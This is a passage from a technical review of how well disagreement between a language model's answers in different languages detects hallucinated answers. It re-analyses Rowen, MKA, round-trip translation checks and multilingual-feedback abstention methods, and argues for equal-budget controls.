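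The best evidence for Rowen's detector comes from an experiment in which Ding and colleagues replaced it with other detectors to decide when to search. SAC3's rephrasing check triggered a search on 24.5% of TruthfulQA questions and led to a final score of 51.02. SAC3 with a second model searched on 20.8% and scored 52.22. Rowen's hybrid searched on 23.0% and scored 59.34. The three searched about equally often, so the hybrid seems to have been better at picking which questions to search on. A detector based on token entropy searched on 59% of the questions but scored only 52.22.

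But this experiment covers only the hybrid, and the search rate of the language check alone is unknown. BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the reference answers, was 7.60 with the language check, 6.85 with the second model, and 15.27 with both. Choosing better moments to search should not double the overlap in wording, so something other than detection may also have differed between the versions of Rowen.

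The comparison on StrategyQA is even weaker, because Rowen and the eight rival detectors may not have been tested on the same questions. The rivals' scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 questions. Rowen scored 75.6%, which is possible with 500 questions but not with 200.

### How many errors the detector caught

The paper gives one direct measure of detection, the hybrid's detection accuracy after tuning, which was 59.0% on TruthfulQA and 73.0% on StrategyQA. This is presumably the share of questions on which the hybrid searched after a wrong first answer or did not search after a right one.

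The baseline for these figures is a rule that gives every answer the same verdict. Unaided ChatGPT was wrong on 52.08% of TruthfulQA questions, so flagging every answer would be right about 52% of the time. It was right on 61.4% of StrategyQA questions, so flagging none would be right about 61% of the time. The hybrid beat these baselines by about 7 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on StrategyQA. The true margins could differ, because the detector judged first answers produced with step-by-step reasoning and a careful prompt, and the error rate of those answers is unknown.

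Precision and recall can be estimated from the same numbers. Take 1,000 TruthfulQA questions, with 521 wrong first answers and 479 right ones, and suppose that x of the 230 flagged answers are wrong. The other 230 − x flags are false alarms, which leaves 479 − (230 − x) right answers without a flag. The number of correct decisions is then

x + 479 − (230 − x) = 590

which gives x ≈ 170. So about 74% of the flagged answers were wrong, but the detector caught only about 33% of the wrong answers. The same calculation for StrategyQA, where the hybrid searched on 20% of the questions, gives a precision of about 79% and a recall of about 41%.

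If these estimates are roughly right, a flag from the hybrid was informative, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. On TruthfulQA, the hybrid would have missed about 350 of the 521 wrong answers. That is plausible because the dataset covers misconceptions, which a model may well have learned in both languages.

The StrategyQA estimate probably overstates the detector's performance. Accuracy rose by 142 answers per 1,000, but the estimate assumes that only 158 of the flagged answers were wrong. The searches would have had to correct at least 142 of those 158, and more if they made any right answers wrong. More likely, the first answers were already better than those of unaided ChatGPT. If 65% of them were right, precision would be 70%, recall would be 40%, and the searches would have had to correct a more plausible 106 of 140 flagged wrong answers. Guessing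 that every answer is right would then score 65%, which reduces the detector's margin over that guess from 12 points to 8.

Tuning may also have inflated the results. Ding and colleagues chose the threshold, the number of rephrasings and the weight of the second model by trying different values on TruthfulQA, and then reported results on the same benchmark. The settings could therefore partly reflect quirks of those questions.

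The most direct evidence for the language check alone is a pair of density plots, one for each check, of consistency scores for right and wrong answers on TruthfulQA. Wrong answers are more common at low scores and right ones at high scores, with some overlap. This supports the basic idea, but there is no AUROC for the check. Li and colleagues report AUROCs for another detector, the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an inference classifier. With the model Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.67 on TruthfulQA and 0.84 on TriviaQA. We can't tell from the Rowen results whether comparing against a Chinese answer would do better or worse than that.

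### German, French and Chinese

Ding and colleagues repeated the language check on TruthfulQA with German and French in place of Chinese. The score was 50.55 with German, 52.26 with French and 57.39 with Chinese. When they put other detectors in the pipeline, including SelfCheckGPT, SAC3 and ones based on token probabilities, the scores ranged from 50.19 to 53.10. German and French fall within that range, so they gave no visible advantage over methods that use only English. The paper's support for using a second language therefore comes from the Chinese result.

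The researchers attribute this to cultural distance. English and German are related languages whose speakers share many cultural references, so a model is likely to give similar answers in both, including similar mistakes. Its Chinese answers should repeat fewer of the mistakes in its English answers. But three languages are a very small sample, and Chinese differs from German and French in several other ways.

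The number of searches may have affected the results for each language. If Chinese answers conflicted with the English ones more often than German answers did, the model would have searched more often with Chinese. More than half of unaided ChatGPT's answers on TruthfulQA were wrong, so even extra searches triggered at random would have had a good chance of targeting a wrong answer. The paper doesn't give search rates for the three languages or say whether the researchers chose a new threshold for each one. They found that the language check and the second-model check needed different thresholds, so German and French might need different ones too. A threshold of 0.6 that suits Chinese could be too low for German if German answers usually agree with the English ones.

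Another possibility is that the extra conflicts came from GPT-3.5's weaker Chinese. The model probably knew less in Chinese than in German or French, translated into it less accurately, and was worse at judging whether a long Chinese answer matched an English one. These problems would produce conflicts unrelated to whether the English answer is right. In Rowen, though, those conflicts trigger a web search, which may improve the answer anyway. The order of the three languages could therefore reverse if they were ranked by precision.

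Chinese may also have given the model access to different knowledge. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) compared Chinese names that a model produced from Chinese prompts with those it produced from English prompts that referred to Chinese culture. Of 105 names, 92 were valid with the Chinese prompts and 77 with the English ones, so the language of a prompt can affect a model's accuracy on Chinese subjects. But TruthfulQA is mostly about misconceptions common among English speakers, and it's not obvious that Chinese text would contain better information about those.

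Chance could reasonably explain the gap of about 14 answers between German and French, but it is a less convincing explanation for the gap of about 42 between French and Chinese. Search rates, precision and recall for each language would distinguish between most of these explanations, and so would a test with Japanese, Korean or Arabic. It would be especially useful to test a culturally distant language in which the model is accurate, because that language should work well if cultural distance explains the results, but not if the model's weakness in a language does.

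Rowen also needs a model that is competent in both languages. For their tests on open models, Ding and colleagues chose three Qwen models because they are strong in Chinese, and left out Llama models because their Chinese answers were weaker. They describe the Qwen results as nearly matching ChatGPT baselines that scored about 50 on TruthfulQA, but this comparison doesn't show how much Rowen improved on the same Qwen models without it.

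### What the check costs

The paper counts six calls to the model per TruthfulQA question for the language check and eight for the hybrid, but it appears to count each stage as a single call. With six rephrasings and separate requests, the language check would need one request each for the reasoning, the short answer and the rephrasings, then six each for the English answers, the translations, the Chinese answers and the comparisons. That makes 27 requests before any web search. Many of them can run at the same time, which reduces the waiting time but not the cost.

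When Ding and colleagues translated only the original question, without rephrasing it, the language check scored 55.34 on TruthfulQA and 72.0 on StrategyQA, compared with 57.39 and 74.0 for the full version. This single English–Chinese comparison kept about four fifths of the gain over unaided ChatGPT while using perhaps a fifth of the requests. Increasing the number of rephrasings from four to six helped noticeably, but going beyond six added little or nothing.

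A single comparison is also easier to interpret, because all the disagreement comes from the change of language. However, it can only produce a yes or a no, while six pairs give a graded score that lets a developer choose how cautious the system should be.

Rowen makes relatively few searches. The hybrid averaged 1.5 retrieval calls per question on TruthfulQA and 0.5 on StrategyQA, compared with 2.1 and 3.9 for FLARE. Adaptive-RAG made fewer on TruthfulQA (0.9) but more on StrategyQA (1.4). Rowen replaces some searches with many model calls, which makes sense only if searching is expensive or often misleading.

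### Later tests

Very little work from 2025 or 2026 measures how well disagreement between languages detects wrong answers to closed-book questions. There seem to be almost no published figures for its AUROC or precision, which are standard metrics for other detectors. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts methods that need only a model's text into five families: asking the model how confident it is, comparing several responses, examining explanations, using several agents, and combining approaches. None of these families is specific to language, although translating a question would fit in the second as another way to vary a prompt.

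Some larger systems include multilingual checks. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes DrHall, a detector that alters how a model arrives at an answer and looks for answers that change as a result. It has six basic transformations and three combined ones, and a vote among languages is only one of its techniques. A score for the whole system therefore wouldn't show how much the languages contributed.

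*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested Rowen's other idea, disagreement between models, more directly by combining it with a measure of how much one model's own answers vary. This raised the average score over eight datasets from 0.617 to 0.718. The score on TruthfulQA, the dataset that Ding and colleagues used for most of their analysis, rose only from 0.528 to 0.579.

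*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of languages, using disagreement between answers to decide when a model should abstain. The pipeline translates a multiple-choice question into six other languages and translates the model's answers back. It selects the answer most similar to the rest, then calculates a confidence score from how closely the other answers match it, with extra weight for near-identical answers. The model abstains if the score is below a cut-off. Duwal tested five small or medium-sized open models on 200 questions in each of six languages, with three sets of helper languages (high-resource, mid-resource and low-resource).

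The best result improved on the best unaided model in four languages and fell short of it in two:

| Language of the question | Best model unaided | Best result with the pipeline | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.245 | 0.420 | +71.2% |
| Indonesian | 0.435 | 0.528 | +21.4% |
| Swahili | 0.285 | 0.342 | +20.1% |
| English | 0.620 | 0.716 | +15.5% |
| Japanese | 0.515 | 0.455 | −11.6% |
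| Yoruba | 0.390 | 0.294 | −24.6% |

These gains compare two different measures. The unaided score is the share of questions answered correctly. The pipeline's score is the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or rightly abstained on, multiplied by the share it answered. A model that was always wrong but abstained at random on half of the questions would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That is higher than any of the five models scored unaided in Bengali, so a large part of the 71% gain could come from the change of measure. The Bengali baselines are also suspicious because all five are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which suggests that the prompts or the automatic marking lost many right answers.

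The English result is more persuasive because random abstention can only lower this score for a model that is right 62% of the time, so an increase to 0.716 must reflect a real improvement. Some of it may come from the vote, which can replace a wrong English answer with a right one from another language, and some from well-chosen abstentions. Duwal's results don't separate these two effects or include a version that samples six answers in English, which might have done as well.

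The choice of helper languages made a large difference in English. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.716 with high-resource helpers (a set that included English itself), 0.556 with mid-resource ones and 0.479 with low-resource ones. It scored 0.620 without the pipeline, so the mid- and low-resource helpers made it worse, as expected from the bound on false alarms. These results also complicate the case for distant languages. The high-resource set included Chinese as well as German and French, but distance alone evidently didn't make Telugu or Zulu useful.

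More recent multilingual work has mostly tried to improve answers rather than detect bad ones. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, work through factual questions in other languages before answering. One experiment collected roughly 234,000 attempts at answering about 18,000 questions in 13 languages. They used these to measure how often a model could find the right answer and how consistent its answers were across languages. A researcher could use the same attempts to calculate how often a conflict between two languages coincides with a wrong answer, and so obtain the precision and AUROC that the Rowen experiments left out.

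## Translating answers back and judging them in other languages

Rowen asks the same question in two languages, so the second answer is a fresh attempt to recall the fact. Some other multilingual checks take an answer that already exists and translate it or grade it, which is a different test. Suppose the imaginary bridge opened in 1931 but the model's English answer is 1947. A check could bring in Portuguese in three ways:

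| Procedure | What happens | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Translate then evaluate | The model answers the question again in Portuguese, and a translator puts that answer into English | Whether the two answers agree |
| Round trip | A translator puts "The bridge opened in 1947" into Portuguese and back into English | Whether the sentence keeps its meaning |
| Grading in another language | The model reads the question and the answer 1947, then comments on the answer in Portuguese | Whether the model accepts its own answer |

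Only translate-then-evaluate compares two separate answers to the question.

### Comparing the answers in English

Programs that compare long answers usually work best in English. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, therefore gave a model the same prompt in English and in another language, translated the second response into English, and scored how well the two matched. The consistency score for a language ℓ is the average over n prompts:

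C(ℓ) = (1/n) Σ E(r_en, T(r_ℓ))

Here r_en and r_ℓ are the two responses, T translates into English, and E is the matching score. For factual prompts, a language model splits each response into claims. It then finds the share of claims in the translated response that the English response supports, and the share of claims in the English response that the translated response supports. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two shares.

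Suppose the English response makes ten claims and the Hindi response makes only four of them. All of the Hindi claims appear in the English response, but only 40% of the English claims appear in the Hindi one, so the score is 0.57 even though the responses never contradict each other. A low score can therefore mean only that one answer is shorter, which is not a sign of hallucination. In one real example, Llama 3 8B explained Mendel's laws of inheritance in 365 words in English but in only 85 when asked in Hindi, though the Hindi response also contained a false claim.

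Gupta and colleagues tested 12 models in 30 languages on 150 factual prompts. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.68, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, 0.32. Aya Expanse 8B, a small multilingual model, averaged 0.61 in Romance languages such as Spanish but 0.06 in Dravidian ones such as Tamil.

Some of this shortfall is noise from the translator and the scoring. To estimate how much, Gupta and colleagues translated English responses into ten languages and back, then scored them against the originals. The scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, so translation and scoring alone lower the score by about 0.1. GPT-4o's score of 0.68 is far enough below that range to suggest that its responses also differed in content.

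But the framework uses the English response as the reference without checking whether it is true, so the score measures only agreement with English. Diskind and colleagues point out that consistency is also confounded with accuracy. To test whether a method improves consistency itself, they compare answer pairs separately depending on whether both answers are right, only one is, or neither is.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) deals with the problem differently, by taking the claims a model judges correctly in English and measuring the share it also judges correctly in the other language. Being wrong in both languages therefore doesn't raise the score. Since every judgment is either true or false, the share the model gets wrong in the other language is exactly the false-alarm rate of a detector that flags an English judgment when the judgment in the other language differs.

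Comparing single answers also mixes differences between languages with random variation from sampling. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) instead defines consistency by the whole distribution of responses. Translating the prompt, sampling a response and translating it back should give nearly the same distribution as sampling in the original language. Suppose a model answers 1931 with 60% probability and 1947 with 40% in both English and Portuguese. It is perfectly consistent by this definition, but one English and one Portuguese answer will conflict 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

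Gupta and colleagues did not test their score as a hallucination detector. Duwal's abstention pipeline does use translated answers to detect hallucinations, and its results depended heavily on how strong the helper languages were.

### Sending one answer out and back

A competent translator who puts the wrong answer, "The bridge opened in 1947", into Portuguese and back will return 1947 every time, so the fabricated date passes the check. Translating the sentence requires no knowledge of the bridge. The check can also reject a true sentence. "The bank opened in 1931" can come back as "The bench opened in 1931", because the Portuguese word *banco* can mean either.

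Round-trip translation comes from translation research, where it was better suited to the task. Someone who can't read Portuguese can still check a Portuguese translation by comparing its English back-translation with the original. Researchers once scored that comparison with BLEU and found that the scores predicted translation quality poorly. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, got much better results by comparing meanings instead of words. Their scores matched human judgments more closely than any entry in a 2019 competition for estimating translation quality without a reference translation.

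Hallucinations in machine translation are easier to check because the output can be compared with its source sentence. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a translation that is detached from its source, as when a sentence about the view from a window becomes "The staff were very friendly and helpful". On a set of German-to-English translations, a model that measures similarity of meaning across languages detected such hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.830 for the translation model's own probabilities. A closed-book answer has no source sentence, and translating it into another language and back only provides a copy of the answer to compare it with.

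Even for translations, the check can miss errors, because the translator may correct them when translating back. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, such as changing a service interval from 30 hours to 300. A small language model then translated the manuals back into English. Leaving aside deleted conditions, which are harder to score, 87% of the planted errors were still visible. After the model was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer, its translations scored better on standard quality measures, but only 67% of the errors remained visible. The worst case was "must" weakened to "should", where the share still visible fell from 94% to 30%.

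The likely reason is that the manuals reuse a lot of text, and the trained model had partly memorised the English. About a fifth of its back-translations copied the English manual word for word. When Oksanen trained the same model to read the English and the translation side by side, its detection rate on the same kinds of error rose from 22% to 90%. Direct comparison therefore looks safer than back-translation for checking a translation, if a suitable checker is available.

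Back-translation can still help people decide what to review. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) translated 3,000 English renderings of Pali texts back into Pali and ranked them by how much of the original wording was missing. The ranking separated major errors from the rest with an AUROC of 0.824. Reviewing the fifth with the most missing wording would have caught 67% of the major errors. The researchers deliberately included many high-risk passages, so these figures might be lower on an ordinary sample.

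*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) tests language models with round-trip translation. The model translates an English paragraph into French, Spanish and German, then translates each version back into English. It repeats all three round trips on each result, producing 27 English paragraphs in the third round. The score is the average similarity in meaning between these paragraphs and the original.

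GPT-4o mini scored 98.0 out of 100, Qwen2.5 72B scored 97.2 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5. For two language pairs, the scores of six models correlated above 0.8 with their results in the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition, which supports using the score to measure translation ability. In one failure, Qwen2.5 7B translated a paragraph of about 290 tokens on European Central Bank policy into French and back, and returned only about 40 tokens. Its round trips through German and Spanish preserved most of the meaning.

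The test does not depend on whether the starting paragraphs are true. Another language model wrote them in the style of news articles, and Hong and colleagues had no need to check their facts. A model that translates well will preserve an invented quotation as faithfully as a real one. The test is useful for choosing a translator for translate-then-evaluate, or for rejecting a language in which a model loses half of what it reads.

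*Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also uses back-translation to make paraphrases, then trains a detector to give the same verdict on the original and the paraphrase. Translating through French worked slightly better than through Chinese or Spanish, possibly because the French versions kept more of the meaning. The method uses translation to reword training data, not to compare a model's answers in different languages.

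### Asking for feedback in related languages

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, keep the original answer and ask the model to review it in other languages. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question in the language in which the user asked it.
2. The model reads the question and its answer, and writes a paragraph of feedback on whether the answer is correct. It does this in three languages related to that of the question.
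3. The model reads all three paragraphs and judges whether the answer is true or false. If it says false, it abstains.

The feedback languages for Bengali are Hindi, Telugu and Nepali, and those for English are German, Dutch and French. Relatedness between languages is the average of six kinds of similarity, including grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography, taken from a database of linguistic features. The measure is rough, since it pairs Chinese with Arabic, Slovak and Danish.

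Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Aya-13B, an open multilingual model, in 26 languages other than English (eight high-resource, 11 mid-resource and seven low-resource). The main questions came from machine-translated versions of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. They compared the method with nine others, including token probabilities, asking the model how confident it is, and a self-consistency check.

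One of the nine, called "back-translation", translates the question into English, has the model decide in English whether to abstain, and applies that decision in the original language. Despite the name, it does not translate any answer into another language and back.

The measure is abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model either gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. These are the averages for the seven low-resource languages, by language of feedback:

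| Feedback | Aya-13B, MMLU | Aya-13B, HellaSwag | GPT-4, MMLU | GPT-4, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as the question | 0.551 | 0.501 | 0.613 | 0.478 |
| English | 0.599 | 0.527 | 0.617 | 0.421 |
| Three random languages | 0.583 | 0.551 | 0.631 | 0.457 |
| Three related languages | 0.635 | 0.577 | 0.678 | 0.592 |

Feedback in related languages scored highest in every column. The paper reports a gain of up to 9.2%, which appears to be relative and to come from GPT-4 on MMLU, where the best other method scored about 0.62. That would be almost 6 percentage points. In high-resource languages, feedback in related languages often brought no gain. For example, GPT-4 scored 0.785 on MMLU with it and 0.789 with English feedback.

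Abstain accuracy can be misleading when a model is usually wrong. For Aya-13B on MMLU, Feng and colleagues also report the share of questions answered rightly minus the share answered wrongly. With related feedback in low-resource languages, it was −0.029. Subtracting it from abstain accuracy removes the right answers from the total and adds the wrong answers that the model gave, which leaves all the wrong answers:

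share of first answers that were wrong = 0.635 + 0.029 = 0.664

Only about 34% of Aya's first answers were right, so a rule that always abstained would have scored 0.664, slightly more than the best method in the table. The feedback still carried some information. Of the answers Aya chose to give after feedback in related languages, 45% were right, compared with 39% after English feedback and 36% after feedback in random languages. The 36% is barely better than giving every answer.

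Using a stronger language for feedback can't explain most of this improvement. Telugu and Nepali are as low-resource as Bengali, and English, the strongest language, did worse than related languages in every column. On MMLU, English feedback did give Aya more than half of the gain that related languages gave over same-language feedback, but it made almost no difference for GPT-4. It also lowered GPT-4's score on HellaSwag.

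Some evidence suggests that disagreement matters. Feng and colleagues translated the three paragraphs of feedback into English and had GPT-4 classify how they related to one another. Related languages produced more conflicting feedback than the alternatives, and abstain accuracy was highest when the paragraphs conflicted. But conflicts may be more common on questions that the model gets wrong, where abstaining is the right decision anyway. The experiment doesn't show how often a conflict accompanied a wrong answer, which we would need to know to use conflicts for detection.

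Another experiment is more informative about the source of the gain. The researchers translated the same feedback into the related languages instead of having the model write new feedback in each one. ChatGPT's low-resource score on MMLU was 0.373 with translated feedback and 0.443 with new feedback. So the benefit seems to come from what the model writes in those languages, rather than from reading several languages at once. With the most distant languages instead of related ones, the score was 0.418.

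Differences of this size may partly be chance. With Aya and random languages, the low-resource score rose from 0.496 with two pieces of feedback to 0.583 with three, then fell to 0.500 with four. The jump at three has no obvious explanation. Three reruns of the main method varied by only about a percentage point in low-resource languages, so the main method's result is steadier than this swing suggests.

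The model's competence in the feedback languages also seems to matter. When Aya wrote the feedback on GPT-4's answers, the low-resource average rose from 0.678 to 0.715, even though GPT-4 was the stronger model overall. In high-resource languages, Aya's feedback made the results worse.

### Deciding whether the feedback should count

Wrong feedback can lead a model to abandon a right answer. In *CausalAbstain*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025) try to estimate whether the model should use the feedback. The model first judges its answer three times without feedback. It then writes three pieces of feedback in each of three related languages and judges the answer true or false after each piece, which gives nine more votes.

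The method compares two effects. The direct effect measures how far the votes without feedback are from a coin toss. The indirect effect measures how far the feedback in language i moves the votes:

direct effect = JSD(votes without feedback, coin toss)

indirect effect of language i = JSD(votes after feedback in i, votes without feedback)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If the direct effect is at least as large as the indirect effect in every language, the method takes the majority of only the three direct votes. Otherwise, it takes the majority of all nine feedback votes.

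In one of the paper's examples, the model chose option C for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was D. Without feedback, its three votes on whether its answer was correct were true, false and true. After feedback in Chinese, the language of the question, they were false, false and true. The indirect effect (0.0137) was larger than the direct effect (0.0034), so the votes after feedback counted. Two of those three were false, so the model correctly abstained.

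With three votes per language, the rule never changes the outcome. Before computing the divergences, the method converts a unanimous vote into a probability of 73% and a two-to-one vote into 58%. If the direct votes are unanimous, the direct effect is about 0.029. In that case, the method ignores feedback that agrees by two to one, because its indirect effect is 0.012. Feedback whose majority disagrees has an effect of at least 0.051. If the direct votes split two to one, the direct effect is 0.003, and feedback with any different split has a larger effect.

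The method ignores the feedback only when the majority in every language already agrees with the direct votes, so counting all nine feedback votes would have led to the same decision. Comparing the effects could change the decision only if there were more votes or if some replies were neither true nor false.

When Sun and colleagues removed the comparison and counted only the feedback, the MMLU score nevertheless fell from 0.545 to 0.522 for Aya-13B and from 0.567 to 0.550 for ChatGPT. Under the published formulas, these drops must have another cause, perhaps new random samples or unreadable replies. The drops also give an idea of how large a difference can be without meaning much.

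CausalAbstain beat the strongest rival in four of six combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-4o, it scored 0.738 on MMLU and 0.754 on HellaSwag, while Feng and colleagues' method scored 0.725 and 0.730. The gains probably come from voting, since CausalAbstain has the model make a separate decision after each piece of feedback, whereas Feng's method has it read all the feedback and decide once.

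Sun and colleagues also varied the feedback language on HellaSwag, averaging over eight languages:

| Feedback | Aya-13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as the question | 0.564 | 0.508 | 0.749 |
| English | 0.577 | 0.588 | 0.723 |
| Random languages | 0.570 | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Related languages | 0.612 | 0.583 | 0.754 |

ChatGPT did as well with feedback in English alone as with feedback in several related languages, so its improvement seems to come from using a stronger language. English feedback made GPT-4o worse, and feedback in related languages gained only half a point over feedback in the question's language. Aya is the only one of the three models that did clearly better with feedback in related languages than with feedback in either English or the question's language.

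That comparison also favours related languages in two ways. Feedback in related languages used nine votes, while feedback in the question's language used three. The researchers also used held-out questions to choose the best set of related languages for each language. Testing nine votes in the question's language would show how much of the gain comes from the extra votes.

### Changing only the language of the grader

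When a model answers in Hindi and then grades the answer in English, any change in the grade could come from the language of the question, the answer or the grading. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. In P(True), a simple form of self-grading, the model is given a question and its own answer and judges whether the answer is true. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the word "True".

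The researchers varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer and the language of the grading instruction among English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, giving 216 combinations. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 960 questions: TriviaQA, a multilingual version of MMLU, and a set about subjects tied to particular countries, such as local history and celebrities.

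Asking for the answer in the same language as the question, or as the grading instruction, raised AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 on TriviaQA and the country-specific questions, but by much less on MMLU. Using one language for the question, answer and grading instruction raised AUROC by less than the sum of the separate effects. Matching languages did not improve calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

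Changing only the grading language couldn't affect accuracy, because the answers stayed the same. It changed average AUROC by at most 0.02, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 0.04. That gap was smallest with French grading instructions and largest with Korean or Chinese ones. Confidence in an individual answer could change far more. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 with English or French instructions but less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones.

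A detector that treated conflicting grades as a warning would have flagged that correct answer. Such conflicts might still be more common among wrong answers, but the study did not test this. Its data would allow this test, because they include six confidence scores, one per grading language, for each of more than a million responses.

The gains Yeom and colleagues measured came from matching languages. On TriviaQA, accuracy and AUROC were both highest when the question and requested answer were in English. But on the country-specific questions, accuracy was highest when both were in the language of the subject.

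Two measurement problems limit what these results can show. Only 61% of a sample of responses were in the requested language, so "answer language" often means only the language the researchers asked for. Automatic marking could also hide a language effect. On MMLU, the models were 20 percentage points more accurate on English questions than on Hindi ones when the researchers checked the chosen option directly, but the difference would have been only 4 points with an automatic judge. The researchers treat the 20 points as an upper bound because some of the Hindi questions were badly translated.

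### Translating an answer before looking for errors

Translating an answer into English can also help a model read it, without requiring the model to recall the fact again. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Karkani, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for a competition to mark the hallucinated parts of texts in 14 languages. The system translated each question and answer into English with Google Translate, then gave the original and the translation to Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

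The system runs three prompts. In the first, Claude marks the errors, and the prompt includes Llama's own answer to the question. In the second, Llama marks them, and the prompt includes Claude's answer. In the third, Llama marks them without a second answer. The final score for each part of the text is the share of the three prompts in which the model marked it. The system came first in Farsi and Czech and second in Italian.

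The score in the next table is the number of characters that both the system and the human annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Language | No translation | The model translates first | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Czech | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Italian | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
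| Spanish | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Using Google Translate gave the best score in 12 of the 13 languages other than English, all except Arabic. The gain was large in Farsi and Czech but negligible in Spanish. It seems to come from working in a language the system handles better, since the system never compares an English answer with a Farsi one. Translating only the instructions into the language of the text usually didn't help, and it made results considerably worse in Arabic and Spanish.

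The size of the effect is uncertain. The untranslated Farsi score of 0.50 is lower than the 0.56 Karkani and colleagues report for a simpler prompt, also without translation, so the versions may have differed in other ways. It's also odd that such large models gained much less from their own translations than from Google's. They had to translate and find the errors in one conversation, which may have made both tasks harder.

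Two of the system's prompts do use disagreement, by letting a model compare the text with another model's answer. Adding those answers raised the Farsi score from 0.69 to 0.75 and the Czech score from 0.56 to 0.59. That part of the gain comes from consulting a second model, and it would be available in English too.

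## Whether a second language tells more than a second sample

A detector that asks a question in two languages also collects more answers, and more answers can help even if they are all in English. Researchers can credit a gain to the second language only if they compare the detector with one that uses the same number of answers in one language. Rowen, for example, collects six English answers and six Chinese ones, so the fair baseline is a check that compares twelve English answers.

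### The equal-budget control

The control compares samples in one language with samples across several, keeping the number of model calls, model, questions, temperature and marking the same. Translation calls should count towards the total, because a one-language check could use them for more samples. The comparison should also include rephrased English questions, because translation changes the wording as well as the language, and SAC3 improved detection by changing the wording alone.

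Taking more than ten samples in one language does little to improve hallucination detection. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tried 10, 15 and 20 samples for semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT on factual questions, and AUROC barely changed. One likely reason is that the model repeats many of the remaining errors in every sample. A developer who already has ten English samples therefore loses little by using the next ten calls for another language. With only three or four calls in total, the choice between more English samples and another language matters more, because the first few samples provide most of the benefit.

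### Independent errors or extra noise

Samples in one language all start from the same words, so a misleading phrase can cause the same mistake each time. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, give an example from MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Each week for 16 weeks, a student has three one-hour classes on each of three days and two two-hour classes on each of two days. Qwen2.5-72B gave the total as 160 hours in English, 112 in Bengali and the correct 272 in the other nine languages. Comparing the English answer with the answer in any other language would have exposed the error, but the example has only one answer per language, so a second English sample might have exposed it too.

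A second language can also produce conflicts just because the model understands it poorly. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, tested models on Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are in a supplied passage, so the model doesn't have to recall them. Qwen 3-4B got 46% right in Urdu and Yoruba but 85% right on the same material in English. By the bound on false alarms, a check in those languages would flag at least 46% of the correct English answers, with a precision of at most 27%.

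Their results for Llama 3.1 8B are harder to interpret. It scored 44% on English translations of the Urdu and Yoruba questions, but 82% on the English versions of questions from high-resource languages. The two sets of English texts should be about equally hard, so there may be a problem with the translations or the scoring.

Extra conflicts can make a detector look better even if they are pure noise. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in English and gets 300 wrong. A detector compares each answer with either a second English sample or a Portuguese answer:

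| Comparison | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second English sample | 120 | 80 | 60% | 40% |
| Portuguese answer | 165 | 235 | 41% | 55% |

The Portuguese check catches 45 more errors but raises 200 more flags. The English check leaves 800 answers unflagged, and 180 of them are wrong. Flagging 200 of those 800 at random would also catch about 45 errors, so in this invented case the Portuguese check does no better than the English one with random flags added. A fair comparison has to use the same number of flags for both checks, or a measure such as AUROC that accounts for false alarms.

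### Why "at least one right" is not detection

*When Languages Disagree* reports an oracle score for language-model judges, which counts an example as solved if any verdict is right. The score rose more from adding languages than from repeated sampling in one language. Each verdict was either true or false, so the oracle failed only when all the verdicts agreed on the wrong answer.

No check for disagreement can catch those unanimous errors, and the study shows that using several languages leaves fewer of them than resampling does. But the oracle score doesn't penalise false alarms. If the verdict is right in one language and wrong in another, the example counts as a success, even though a detector might have flagged the right verdict. The oracle also requires knowing in advance which verdict is right.

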